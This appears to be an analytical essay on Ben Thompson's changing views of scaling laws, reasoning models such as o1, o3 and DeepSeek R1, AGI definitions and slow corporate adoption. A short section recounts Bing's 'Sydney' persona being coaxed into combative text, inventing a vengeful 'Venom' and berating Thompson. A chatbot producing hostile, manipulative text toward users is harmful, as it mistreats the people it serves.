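# Ben Thompson's views on scaling laws, reasoning models and AGI, 2022 to 2026

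## What Thompson expected of language models before reasoning models, 2022 to mid-2024

Ben Thompson writes Stratechery, a subscription newsletter on the strategy of technology companies that he started in March 2013. Since 2022 much of his writing has been about large language models (LLMs), neural networks trained to predict the next piece of text. He often returns to how fast AI improves and why, whether it amounts to artificial general intelligence (AGI), and how soon it will change the economy, and his answers have changed as the products have. In late 2022 he described ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, as a pattern matcher whose output a person has to check. By September 2026, as the blogger Manton Reece (2026) quotes him, he defined AGI as AI that learns continuously, which he thought current models did not do.

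Thompson writes about business strategy and is not a machine-learning researcher. His evidence about AI is mostly what companies do, what their products cost and what happened when he tried them. He interned at Apple and then worked at Microsoft, where he helped recruit apps for Windows 8. On the Acquired podcast episode *Stratechery (with Ben Thompson)* (2022), he described the gap he had set out to fill: many sites reviewed products and Wall Street covered financial results, but few people explained the strategy that connects them. The hosts listed Mark Zuckerberg, Satya Nadella and Jensen Huang among the executives he had interviewed, and said many of his interviewees read him regularly.

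### How the models of 2022 worked

A language model handles text as tokens, small pieces that are often shorter than a word. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, usually one of the likelier ones, and adds it to the text. The model then repeats the calculation on the longer text. An answer of a few paragraphs takes hundreds of these steps. The chatbot of 2022 had no separate memory of the conversation, so the program sent the model the earlier questions and answers along with each new question.

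A model that answers in one pass cannot go back on an early mistake. Each token becomes part of the input for all the later ones, and no step deletes it. If the second line of a solution contains a wrong sum, the likeliest continuation is usually text that fits the wrong sum. Nothing prevents the model from writing "that was wrong" and starting again, but the early chatbots seldom did so unprompted. Small error rates also add up. Suppose a calculation takes 20 steps, each with a 97 per cent chance of being right, and the errors are independent. The whole comes out right about 54 per cent of the time. (OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, spent computing power on intermediate steps before answering, partly to deal with this weakness.)

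Until then developers improved their models largely by enlarging pretraining, the first and biggest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection. A scaling law describes what the extra size buys. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known one in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token, so lower is better. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, since nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the constants from their training runs: E is 1.69, A is about 406, B about 411, a about 0.34 and b about 0.28.

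For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the size term is 0.08 and the data term is 0.16, for a loss of about 1.94. A model four times as large, trained on only 300 billion tokens, needs roughly the same computing power but has a higher loss, about 1.99. Doubling the first model to 140 billion parameters without adding data lowers its loss by less than 0.02. Returns diminish, but they are predictable, which gave companies a reason to spend. The formula predicts average error over a large body of text. It doesn't directly predict whether a model will get a particular question right or what anyone would pay for it.

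In 2026 developers still pretrain their large models, but they now treat pretraining as one of several sources of progress, alongside later reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts) and computing power used while the model answers.

### Having an idea, giving it form, checking it

In September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release, Thompson's Stratechery article *The AI Unbundling* placed generative AI in a history of communication. It divided the life of an idea into five stages: creation, substantiation (giving the idea a form, such as an essay or a picture), duplication, distribution and consumption. Writing separated consumption from the rest, because a reader no longer had to be in the room with the speaker. Printing made duplication cheap, and the Internet did the same for distribution. Creation and substantiation were still joined, because a person with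 an idea also had to write or draw it. Thompson thought AI was about to remove that requirement.

He illustrated the essay with Midjourney, an image generator, and the results were poor. He asked for a door ajar with light flooding through the crack and got a flood of water, and his newspaper boy was missing several limbs. The pictures still conveyed what he meant, which was enough for his purposes.

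Thompson expected creators whose work resembled everyone else's to face competition from material that cost almost nothing to make, while highly distinctive creators would use AI tools to become more productive and so more valuable. He also began to doubt his own assumption that AI would concentrate power in a few companies. Roon, a pseudonymous writer on AI, had argued that the quantity of data now mattered more than its cleanliness. Thompson reasoned that if barely filtered text from the Internet was good enough, Google and Facebook had less of an advantage from their carefully curated data. Stable Diffusion, an open image model that people could run on their own computers, seemed to support this. His argument covered the scale of data but left out the cost of computing power, and he did not hold to it for long.

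A few hours after ChatGPT's release, Thompson asked it a question for his daughter, who was preparing to play Thomas Hobbes in a classroom trial of Napoleon. It answered confidently, with a citation, that Hobbes had proposed the separation of powers, when in fact he defended absolute monarchy. In Stratechery's *AI Homework*, published in early December 2022, Thompson guessed that ChatGPT associated John Locke's ideas with Hobbes because homework assignments on the Internet so often mention the two together.

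Thompson compared ChatGPT to a calculator. A calculator returns 8,742 for 4,839 + 3,948 − 45 every time. ChatGPT got that sum wrong, although it could list the first ten prime numbers, which presumably appear on many web pages. Thompson saw this as a difference in kind, because ChatGPT had no internal record of right and wrong, only statistics about which bits of language go together. Teachers had coped with calculators by making pupils show their working, but that doesn't help when the machine can write out the working too. He proposed that schools require pupils to use AI, deliberately give them some wrong answers, and grade them on the errors they catch, with the human acting as verifier and editor.

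The better evidence in the essay comes from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. Its moderators had temporarily banned ChatGPT's answers after thousands arrived within days. The answers took no effort to produce and looked plausible but were often wrong, and readers often needed some knowledge of the subject to spot a bad one. Thompson used the case to support his point about editing, but it also exposes a difficulty with that point, because checking an answer can take more effort than producing it, and only some people can do the checking.

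### Sydney

Two months later Thompson concluded that he had paid too much attention to mistakes. Microsoft had added a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology to its search engine, Bing. Thompson at first reviewed it as a search tool, noting in Stratechery's *New Bing, and an Interview with Kevin Scott and Sam Altman* that it linked to its references and had information about recent events. Users then found that some prompts made Bing stop writing like an assistant and produce combative, emotional text under the name Sydney.

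Thompson spent about two hours drawing this out. The searches irritated him because each one tended to bring back the ordinary Bing, since the program weighted the most recent answer heavily. He got Bing to invent an opposite of Sydney called Venom and to describe the revenge Venom might take on a student who had revealed the Sydney name. After he called Sydney a girl and refused to apologise, Bing wrote a farewell saying he was not a good person. In mid-February 2023, in an update to Stratechery subscribers that he later opened to everyone, he called the exchange the most surprising computer experience of his life.

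The episode changed what he thought conversational AI was for. He now argued that making things up, though a defect in a search engine, is what a companion or entertainer is supposed to do. He did not think Sydney was sentient, though he felt some sympathy for Blake Lemoine, the engineer Google had fired after he declared its LaMDA chatbot sentient. He expected large companies to back away from such products and someone else to sell them. He also doubted that the technology threatened Google's search business, because he now saw it as a successor to Facebook's and TikTok's feeds that would make content for each individual user.

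This is weak evidence about AI, because one practised writer spent two hours steering a chatbot towards the most dramatic text he could get and then described how the exchange felt. It does support a narrower point about demand that he had made the day before, that people might not care much about accuracy if they enjoyed the conversation.

Thompson returned to accuracy in March 2023, in Stratechery's *ChatGPT Gets a Computer*. Stephen Wolfram had published questions that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, got wrong, and OpenAI had just let ChatGPT call outside services, including Wolfram's calculation engine, Wolfram|Alpha. With that connection, ChatGPT answered the questions correctly. Thompson took this as a sign that people had been comparing language models with the wrong thing. He drew on Jeff Hawkins, the founder of Palm, who holds that the brain works by constantly predicting its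 inputs. If so, "it only predicts" is a weak objection to machine intelligence, and a model that is bad at exact sums needs a computer for the same reason a person does. Thompson conceded that Hawkins's theory was unproven, and the test questions came from Wolfram, whose own product answered them. The essay shows that in 2023 Thompson looked for reliability outside the model, in a human editor or a conventional program, and did not yet discuss a model that checks its own work.

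### AGI, model size and the pace of progress

Thompson hardly mentions AGI in these essays. The term is absent from those on homework, Sydney and plug-ins. It does appear in Stratechery's *OpenAI's Misalignment and Microsoft's Gain*, written in November 2023, the weekend OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Thompson mentions AGI there mainly as the one thing Microsoft's perpetual licence to OpenAI's technology did not cover, and the other mentions are in passages he quotes from others. According to the newsletter Singulariti's *Reviewing Stratechery*, he had written in 2017 about the usual division into narrow, general and super intelligence, with general meaning roughly as capable as a human. The public essays are only part of his output, since he also wrote for subscribers and recorded podcasts, including an episode on AI risk in March 2023.

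Thompson wrote about how scale would affect competition between companies, rather than forecasting what larger models would be able to do. In January 2023 he predicted that the first wave of generative AI would mostly benefit the biggest technology companies, and that November he called AI a sustaining innovation "in the short to medium-term". A sustaining innovation improves what established companies already sell, while a disruptive one lets newcomers displace them. He reasoned from cost, because OpenAI had needed so much computing power that it gave Microsoft rights to its technology in exchange for credits on Microsoft's cloud. This is hard to reconcile with his hope in September 2022 that AI would spread power around. In April 2024 he described Google's cloud conference as the company's most impressive assertion yet that it had the advantage of scale in AI.

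President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, and Thompson attacked it that week in Stratechery's *Attenuating Innovation (AI)*. He objected to what he called its limits on model size, which he thought large companies would find easiest to live with. The order required developers to report to the government above a threshold of computing power, but it did not ban larger models. He argued that nobody knew what AI would become, so regulators should wait for real harms. He endorsed the conclusion of Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive who was not even sure that AI would be the next great computing platform. But an unknowable future is an awkward argument for waiting, because it gives no more reason to expect mild harms than severe ones.

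By mid-2024 Thompson expected AI to take a long time to make a difference. In *An Interview with Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman About Apple and AI*, a June conversation with the two investors, Thompson (2024) suggested that more profound innovations take longer to have an effect. The Internet took about 15 years to arrive at the endless personalised feed, and in the meantime publishers put articles on web pages with an advertisement beside them. He thought AI was still at that early stage, and nobody had found the product that no one could have imagined beforehand. Friedman described a debate among researchers over whether computing power, new algorithms or data was holding progress back, but he thought the shortage people felt was in products.

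Thompson wanted AI to be a tool, like the computer Steve Jobs called a bicycle for the mind, but he was less sure that it would stay one. In May 2024, in Stratechery's *The Great Flattening*, he asked whether AI would be a bicycle that people control or an unstoppable train. He said the answer depended on whether a few gatekeepers or many competing suppliers owned the models.

The idea that such a tool helps experts most comes from Thompson's 2022 work, which held that distinctive creators gain the most and that an editor has to know enough to spot a mistake. According to a third-party summary, his 2026 essay *Agents Over Bubbles* made the same judgement in retrospect, saying that the first ChatGPT was useful for experts and useless for most other people, though this blunter wording may not be his own. That is hard to reconcile with the more than 100 million weekly users he had reported in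 November 2023, unless many of them, like Thompson when he talked to Sydney, were not looking for facts.

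## How o1, o3 and DeepSeek R1 changed his account of scaling, September 2024 to early 2025

In 2023 Thompson had looked to a human editor or a calculating program to make a language model's output reliable. On 16 September 2024, four days after OpenAI released o1, he told his subscribers about the model, which could catch its own mistakes. o1 was OpenAI's first reasoning model, a language model trained to write out and check intermediate steps before answering.

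His example was a crossword. A wrong word in a crossword spoils the words that cross it, and an ordinary language model tends to build on its early mistakes. Thompson noted that a larger model makes each wrong token less likely but never rules one out. He thought that telling the model to go step by step did not fix this, because the model still produces the steps in a single sequence. o1 solved the puzzle, though it took a very long time. Thompson reprinted the argument later that month in Stratechery's *Enterprise Philosophy and the First Wave of AI*.

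He gave two reasons in a summary that Reece quoted the same day. The first was that OpenAI had explicitly trained o1 on how to solve problems. The second was that o1, when answering, follows several lines of reasoning, picks the best and works through it step by step, going back when it detects an error.

### Computing power spent on the answer

Thompson's main inference was that o1 can give better answers by using more computing power, without a larger model. With an ordinary model, he reasoned, faster chips deliver the same answer sooner, and improving the answer requires a larger model and therefore more memory to hold it. He quoted this argument at length the following January in Stratechery's *AI’s Uneven Arrival*.

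His evidence was two charts in OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that show o1's accuracy on the AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students. One plots accuracy against the computing power used in training, and the other against inference-time compute, the computing power used while the model is answering. Both show computing power on a logarithmic scale, on which equal steps along the axis multiply it by the same factor. Accuracy climbs steadily in both charts, so each further gain of the same size takes several times as much computing power as the one before.

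Thompson seems to have misread the training chart as showing the familiar rule that more parameters bring more accuracy. OpenAI had plotted the amount of reinforcement learning, and said that the constraints on scaling this differ substantially from those on scaling pretraining. o1 had opened two new ways to spend computing power, but in September Thompson wrote about only one of them.

His contrast with earlier models was also slightly oversimplified, because his rule holds only for a model that answers once. In a 2026 lecture at Stanford, Noam Brown of OpenAI gave the example of Minerva, a mathematical language model from 2022. Its score on a set of competition problems rose from 33.6 to 50.3 per cent when it answered each question many times and the researchers took the most common answer. Extra computing power could therefore already improve accuracy, though this method stopped helping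 before 100 answers.

Thompson compared o1's extra computing power to additional branch predictors in a processor. When a program reaches a fork, a branch predictor guesses which way it will go so that the processor can start work on that path without waiting. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the work. More predictors would need more registers and cache, the small fast memories that hold work in progress, so he pictured o1 as having a kind of memory that expands while it explores. He admitted that the analogy was imperfect. It conveys the abandoned attempts and the memory they take up, but not the point he wanted to explain, which was that o1's extra work can change the answer. A processor that guesses wrong loses only time and still reaches the same result.

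Thompson thought the cost and the wait would matter less if a model replaced an employee than if an employee used it as a tool. The model's cost could then be compared with the employee's pay, and he expected even the most expensive model to cost far less. He also trusted the technology industry to solve any problem that more computing power could solve. That week, the Georgetown research centre CSET (2024) reached a similar view of where the money would go, expecting heavy continuous spending on inference on top of the up-front cost of training.

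### One line of reasoning or several

OpenAI's description of o1 supports the first half of Thompson's explanation. The company used reinforcement learning on the chain of thought, the text in which the model works through a problem. OpenAI wrote that o1 learned through this training to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and try another approach when one was failing.

The description does not mention several streams or a choice among them. OpenAI reported separate AIME scores for o1 of 74 per cent with one answer per question, 83 per cent with the most common of 64 answers, and 93 per cent when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 answers. The separate scores suggest that o1 did not ordinarily generate many answers and choose among them by itself, but they aren't proof, because OpenAI hid o1's raw chain of thought and did not publish its design.

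*Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1*, from the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, shared Thompson's view that the model searched among alternatives while the user waited. Lambert later argued in *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* that all of the "search" instead happened in the reinforcement learning, with no tree of alternatives at answer time. *o1 a technical primer* similarly describes the model as searching implicitly, by trying things out within its chain of thought. In December 2024 Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, called o1 "just" a language model trained with reinforcement learning.

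The best outside evidence came in January 2025, when the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek published its reasoning model R1 and a paper on how it was made. R1 checked and revised its own work in one long chain of thought. The paper listed tree search, in which a program branches out from partial answers and scores the branches, among DeepSeek's unsuccessful attempts.

Thompson was right about the training, the self-correction and the value of more computing power. His claim about parallel streams was a guess, and probably wrong for the standard o1. Like the older models, o1 writes one token after another and cannot delete any of them, but it has learned to write that a step was wrong and start again. The weakness he had called fundamental to such models was largely a result of how developers trained them.

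### What o3's extra points cost

OpenAI announced a stronger reasoning model, o3, in December 2024. Thompson's favourite evidence of its ability was its results on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for language models. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model without reasoning, had scored 5 per cent. ARC Prize, which runs the test, found that o3 scored 75.7 per cent at a low-compute setting and 87.5 per cent with 172 times the computing power.

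A 172-fold increase is about 2.24 tenfold increases, so the 11.8-point gain works out to roughly 5 points per tenfold increase. Two measurements are too few to establish a curve, and the gains have to shrink as the score nears 100.

The low setting cost $17 to $20 a puzzle, while ARC Prize could pay a person about $5 to solve one. If cost rises in proportion to computing power, the high setting cost around $3,000 or more a puzzle. On 100 puzzles, it would solve about 12 more than the low setting, at an extra cost of $25,000 to $29,000 for each additional puzzle solved.

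At its high setting, o3 worked somewhat as Thompson had imagined o1 working. ARC Prize reported 1,024 sampled answers per puzzle, compared with six at the low setting. François Chollet, its co-founder, interpreted o3 itself as a search over chains of thought, according to the programmer Simon Willison in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*. But Thompson overstated the role of answer-time computing when he wrote that it dictated how far o3 outperformed o1. o3 achieved most of its gain over GPT-4o even at the low setting, after OpenAI had trained it on the public practice puzzles. ARC Prize also said, in a passage Thompson quoted, that brute force alone did not explain the scores.

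Thompson expected the expense to become "immaterial" in the long run compared with the cost of people, who also need coordinating and motivating. At first, however, the estimates rose. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025) pointed out in April that ARC Prize had raised its figure for the low setting from $20 to $200 a puzzle, and he presumed that the figure for the high setting had risen from $3,000 to $30,000.

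In the passage Thompson quoted, ARC Prize expected o3's performance for its cost to improve dramatically within months or years. If the price fell tenfold a year, for example, a puzzle that cost $200 to solve would reach the human price of $5 in about 19 months, and one that cost $30,000 would take about three years and nine months.

A fall like that would confirm Thompson's forecast for any fixed task. It would be weaker evidence about a company's total bill, since people may set harder problems and let the models work on them for longer when answers are cheaper.

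### R1-Zero and the "takeoff scenario"

Thompson first wrote about R1 on 21 January 2025 and thought he had covered it. Six days later, with Nvidia's shares falling sharply, he published a long *DeepSeek FAQ* on Stratechery. He was most interested in R1-Zero, a companion to R1 that DeepSeek had made with reinforcement learning alone.

Companies had usually fine-tuned their chatbots on human judgements of which answers were better. DeepSeek took an ordinary pretrained model, V3-Base, and gave it questions in mathematics, code and logic. It rewarded the model for correct answers and for using the required format, with a section of thinking before the answer. Nobody graded the individual steps, and the model had no human-written solutions to imitate.

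For each question R1-Zero produced 16 answers, according to Brown's slides for Stanford. The training method then compared each answer with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Leaving the format reward aside, suppose four of the 16 answers are right and earn 1, while the rest earn 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are wrong, they have the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the question.

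This training raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME problems from 15.6 per cent to 71.0 per cent with a single answer per problem. Taking the most common of many answers raised the score to 86.7 per cent, which DeepSeek compared with that of an early version of o1. The model's answers also grew longer as its accuracy rose. In one much-quoted case, an intermediate version of the model stopped partway through a problem and re-evaluated its approach, which DeepSeek called an "aha moment".

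Thompson took this as powerful support for *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton's essay arguing that general methods with enough computing power beat methods built on human knowledge. Thompson concluded that, with enough computing power and data, the model "will teach itself". That fairly describes how R1-Zero learned to check and revise its work, but people had chosen questions with checkable answers. The model also started from a pretrained network that already got some of them right, and without those occasional successes it would have had nothing to learn from.

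R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek began R1's training with thousands of worked examples and then applied reinforcement learning. It used the resulting model to generate new training examples, kept the good ones, and retrained V3-Base on them together with other data, followed by a last round of reinforcement learning. Thompson thought this sounded a lot like OpenAI's method for o1.

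He also suspected distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. He did not know that DeepSeek had copied from American models, but he said it would be odd if it hadn't, and he saw gaps in R1's abilities that pointed to o1 Pro, a more expensive version of o1. From distillation and R1-Zero, he concluded that AI models were teaching each other and themselves, and wrote, "We are watching the assembly of an AI takeoff scenario in realtime." In a takeoff, AI systems help build better ones, which do the same in turn, so progress speeds up. He asked whether AGI was close and answered that it definitely seemed so.

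DeepSeek's documented recipe is better evidence for this than the suspected distillation. The recipe used one model to generate training data for the next, while distillation mainly brings a student model closer to its teacher, and Thompson judged R1 competitive with o1 but well behind o3. Engineers still had to design each stage of the recipe, and the reinforcement learning worked best where a program could check the answer. DeepSeek had shown some of the parts of a takeoff, but not that they would reinforce one another, which was Thompson's forecast.

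### The case for pretraining

In late 2024, several reports said that larger pretraining runs were bringing smaller gains. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a divided industry. Sam Altman said there was no wall. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, saw no evidence of levelling off but added that progress could stop at any time. In December, analysts at SemiAnalysis argued that scaling was continuing through inference and new methods used after pretraining.

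Thompson did not discuss these reports in *AI's Uneven Arrival*, but the article makes his view of pretraining clear. He did not expect reasoning models to displace ordinary ones, which made better chatbots and would stay faster and cheaper. He thought reasoning models would write synthetic data (text that a model produces for use in training), which would improve the ordinary models and allow pretraining to scale further. He also saw a large "product overhang", meaning that companies had not yet built products that used what the models could already do. He had said much the same to Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman six months before. If he was right about the overhang, a pause in pretraining would not have stopped AI from becoming more useful.

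The part about synthetic data was the least certain. OpenAI employees had said that such data made Orion, later released as GPT-4.5, too much like its predecessors. A reasoning model might produce better data, because it can write worked solutions and a program can discard the wrong ones. DeepSeek did something similar with R1, but after pretraining rather than during it.

Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, was for Thompson a new example of scaling by brute force. On 18 February he said that it appeared to be state of the art and that it increased the pressure to spend more. A week later, in Stratechery's *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness*, he called it his favourite model so far. Its answers were more detailed and it got mathematics right, but it rambled and its explanations were hard to follow, which he blamed on too little fine-tuning with human feedback.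 He used its speed to explain why ordinary models still mattered. He wanted fast responses in conversation, and slower reasoning models for research and other long tasks.

Thompson contrasted Grok 3 with DeepSeek, which had used ingenious engineering to get good results from weaker chips. xAI had bought the best Nvidia chips and built the biggest cluster yet, and the result was "better, but not astronomically so". This is consistent with his remark about pressure to spend, because even a modest lead may be very valuable in a close race. A modest improvement is also roughly what the scaling law predicts. In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, multiplying both the parameters and the data of their 70-billion-parameter model by 3.2 takes about ten times the computing power and lowers the loss from about 1.94 to 1.86.

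OpenAI released GPT-4.5 two days after that essay. Its *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) presents the model, which does not use reasoning, as the company's largest and a step forward in scaling up pretraining. Andrej Karpathy, whom Willison quotes in *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*, said it used ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute and was a little better at everything, in ways that were hard to point to. When he asked the public to choose between its answers and those of the older GPT-4o, GPT-4o won four rounds out of five. Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind* (2025) listed enormous costs, a dwindling supply of good data and diminishing returns as problems with scaling up pretraining.

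Thompson said little about GPT-4.5 when he spoke to Altman two weeks later for Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*. He said people had been expecting GPT-5 for a long time, and replied "I know, but we're greedy" when Altman reminded him that GPT-4.5 had only just come out.

Google's Gemini 3, released that November, gave stronger support to pretraining. Oriol Vinyals of Google DeepMind credited improvements in both pretraining and post-training for a jump over Gemini 2.5 as big as any the company had seen, the investor Tomasz Tunguz reported. Vinyals was praising his own company's model, and pretraining can improve without using more compute or data. Still, his account fits Thompson's expectation that pretraining would remain important alongside reasoning.

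## AGI as a worker that can be trusted with a task, and why he expected slow economic change, January 2025 to January 2026

o3 also led Thompson to define AGI, a term he had hardly used in his early essays on language models. In *AI's Uneven Arrival*, published on Stratechery in January 2025, he defined AGI as AI that people can hand a task and rely on to finish it "at a good-enough rate". Artificial superintelligence (ASI) was "the ability to come up with the tasks in the first place".

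These definitions borrow an image from a Stanford talk by the investor Keith Rabois, who divided a company's staff into barrels and ammunition. A barrel can take an idea from conception to a finished product and bring other people along. Most people, including most very good ones, are ammunition, and do their best work once a barrel gives them direction. A company can only pursue as many projects as it has barrels, so hiring more engineers often adds little. Thompson thought of an ordinary language model as a rifle sight, which helps a skilled person aim. After o3, he thought AI could be the ammunition.

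ASI as Thompson defines it only loosely resembles a barrel, because plenty of ordinary employees think up their own tasks and a barrel also has to win over colleagues. His definition is about initiative, whereas most writers use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than any person.

He never put a number on "good-enough". The previous September he had predicted that companies would work out the expected cost of mistakes by agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks of many steps with little supervision. He also noted that Salesforce planned to charge $2 for each call its agents completed. Suppose a person handles the same call for $10 and never gets it wrong, so the agent saves $8. If a botched call costs $50 to put right, the agent is worth using if it fails on less than 16 per cent of calls. If a botched call costs $500, the limit is 1.6 per cent. The same model could therefore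 be AGI in one job and not in another, which is odd for a definition of general intelligence.

OpenAI set a higher standard for AGI than Thompson did. Its 2018 charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In February 2025 Altman spoke of a system that could tackle increasingly complex problems at human level in many fields. That month OpenAI also said it had long envisioned AGI as capable of producing new scientific research. Thompson complained that these definitions were hard to keep track of and called his own, which a system could meet by doing a routine job reliably, "rather more modest".

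### Deep Research as an employee

OpenAI released Deep Research on 2 February 2025. The user asks a question, and a version of o3 searches the web, reads what it finds, changes direction when necessary and writes a report, usually within tens of minutes. Later that month, Thompson wrote in Stratechery's *Deep Research and Knowledge Value* that the tool "feels like AGI" and that he had gained a new employee for $200 a month.

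He tried it first on Apple's latest earnings, which he had already analysed himself. When he made a generic request for a report in his style, it produced what he considered a decent summary. He then added his own views to the request. He thought that services were carrying Apple's revenue, and that its decline in China went back nearly a decade, with a reprieve when American chip restrictions hurt Huawei. He also doubted Apple's claim that its AI features were selling iPhones. The second report was much better and drew on points from his old articles. He said that if a person had written it, he would consider hiring them as a research assistant, but he had learned nothing from it.

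Deep Research was more useful to Thompson on a subject he knew less well. He was about to interview Bill McDermott, the chief executive of the software company ServiceNow, and asked it for background on McDermott and the company. The report saved him enough time to justify the price of the month's subscription. The interview questions it suggested were mediocre, so he did some more reading and wrote his own.

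In the third trial, Thompson used Deep Research to look into a medical problem that a friend had had for over a year and had seen several doctors about. In ten minutes it identified a possible cause that a specialist had raised with the friend only the week before. Thompson acknowledged that nobody yet knew whether this was the right cause. The result is also hard for outsiders to judge, because he kept the prompt and the report private, and a list of possible causes can easily include one that a doctor has also suggested.

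His most detailed prompt produced the worst result. He asked about another friend's industry, including its main companies, customers and supply chain, and got a report that looked complete but left out a major company in the supply chain. The company was privately held and barely had a web page. Thompson noticed the omission only because his friend worked in the industry. He wrote that anyone else would have come away with the illusion of knowledge.

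In these trials Thompson was judging Deep Research as an employee, which is why he could say that it felt like AGI and also that it created no new knowledge. A research assistant is paid to gather and organise what other people have found out. In the Apple report, the ideas were his and Deep Research supplied the supporting material. This fell short of the new scientific research OpenAI hoped for, but his own definition of AGI didn't require it.

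The industry report is a problem even for the modest definition, because that definition includes the word "trusted". An employer can tolerate a known rate of errors, but nothing in the report shows that a company is missing, and a reader who could spot the omission would hardly need the report. A human researcher might have missed the company too, or might have called someone in the industry. Four subjects are also too few to establish a success rate, so "feels like" was a fair description of the evidence.

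Thompson concluded from the failure that if AI can quickly find anything public, unpublished facts become more valuable. He also admitted that he was never going to hire a researcher, partly because he learns so much from doing the searching himself. The AI therefore displaced nobody. It saved him time and improved his preparation, but neither benefit shows up directly in a count of articles published.

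### Why he doubted the companies

In January 2025 Altman wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produced. Thompson accepted Altman's optimism about the technology in *AI's Uneven Arrival*, but doubted that most companies could use such agents so soon. He explained why with a long digression on advertising.

In 2016, Procter & Gamble, the maker of Tide and Pampers and the world's biggest advertiser, cut back on narrowly targeted Facebook ads because it had found that they did little for it. Thompson argued that everything about the company suited mass advertising. It made goods in enormous quantities for broad groups of people, advertised to those groups through agencies, and sold the goods later in shops where it had paid for shelf space. Facebook was good at finding individuals who would buy something online immediately, and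 it charged more for narrower targeting.

Other businesses were built on what Facebook could do. A boycott by large advertisers in 2020 barely affected the company. Its 100 biggest advertisers brought in less than a fifth of its advertising revenue early in 2019, and most of the rest came from about eight million smaller ones, many of which could not have existed without Facebook.

Thompson thought agents would have a similar history. A company's documented procedures leave gaps that employees fill with their own experience and knowledge, and using an agent would expose those gaps. He therefore expected the most important customers for AI to be mostly new companies, including very small ones with perhaps one person who can carry a project through and many AI agents to help. For established companies with advantages in the physical world, he expected the change to take years.

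He had reached the same timescale with a different argument in September 2024. His Stratechery article *Enterprise Philosophy and the First Wave of AI* compares AI with the mainframe. Photographs of bank back offices from 1908, 1936 and 1970 all show rooms of people keeping accounts by hand. Bank of America was by then moving this work to computers, and most large companies soon followed. Executives made that decision, and they didn't need the bookkeepers to learn to work differently, because the computers replaced them.

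The personal computer spread instead through employees' own initiative. An employee with an Apple II and VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet, could model the business, but employees without that initiative got little from the computer. Thompson thought Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant sold at $30 per employee per month, had the same problem, because a company could buy it for everyone and still fail to change how they worked. He expected large companies to get more from replacing people, through projects that executives would impose. He thought these projects would take years, with much of that time spent making scattered data usable.

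Both comparisons imply a delay, but they differ on who benefits. Big, old companies were the mainframe's best customers, and in September Thompson had called top-down projects in such companies the biggest opportunity in AI. Four months later he expected the most important customers to be newcomers. In a parenthesis, he made an exception for wholesale replacement of jobs, as with the mainframe. That exception is large, because he thought the purpose of agents was to replace workers.

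The advertising analogy works best where a company has to reorganise before it can gain anything, but it is weaker at explaining why the company has to. Procter & Gamble's difficulty lay partly in its products, since almost every household buys detergent and there is little point in paying extra to find the ones that do. An insurer's call centre already consists of separate tasks, and the insurer can hand some of them to an agent without changing what it sells. Language models can also read untidy documents and follow instructions in ordinary English, so companies may need to reorganise less for them than for earlier software. Programmers at established companies also adopted AI tools without waiting for new companies to do so first. Dubach, in *Is AI Really Eating the World?*, cites a GitHub figure of 92 per cent of developers using AI coding tools.

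In Thompson's account, Procter & Gamble had taken most of its ad-buying in-house by 2025, and automated systems could give it both mass reach and efficiency. If companies took nine years to adapt to agents, he would be right to expect slow change in 2025, and the incumbents might still do well.

### The forecast after a year

Agents did arrive in 2025, but most companies reported little change in their results. Ivan Yotzov, Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* (2026). About 70 per cent of the firms used AI, but more than 80 per cent said it had affected neither their employment nor their productivity over the previous three years.

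Thompson had doubted that most companies' output would change materially by the end of 2025. The figures are good evidence that it didn't, although they are executives' impressions and could miss a small gain. They provide less evidence about his explanation. The firms that used AI tended to be younger and more productive, as he would have expected, but that doesn't show they benefited from using it.

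Dubach cites McKinsey data showing that most companies' agents were still in pilots or experiments. If those pilots stalled because the companies' procedures were full of gaps, Thompson was also right about the cause. If they stalled because the agents made too many mistakes, the technology was at fault, and he conceded too much to Altman. The two causes are hard to separate in practice, because an agent that lacks unwritten knowledge makes mistakes.

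Thompson defined a threshold for AGI and thought AI was close to it, but he expected the economy to lag well behind. *AGI is not a milestone*, an essay from 2025, goes further, arguing that no threshold of capability leads to sudden economic effects and that a company's announcement of AGI would have no implications for businesses.

### Software companies and their seats

In his advertising analogy, Thompson compared software companies to advertising agencies, whose business depended on the old way of working. Agencies took a commission on the advertisements they placed, and most business software companies charge "per seat", meaning for each employee who uses the product. In both cases the customer pays for a proxy for the result. Thompson expected customers to pay for AI by the completed task, as advertisers pay Facebook for a sale. He thought the per-seat model was doomed in the long run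 but might last longer than people expected.

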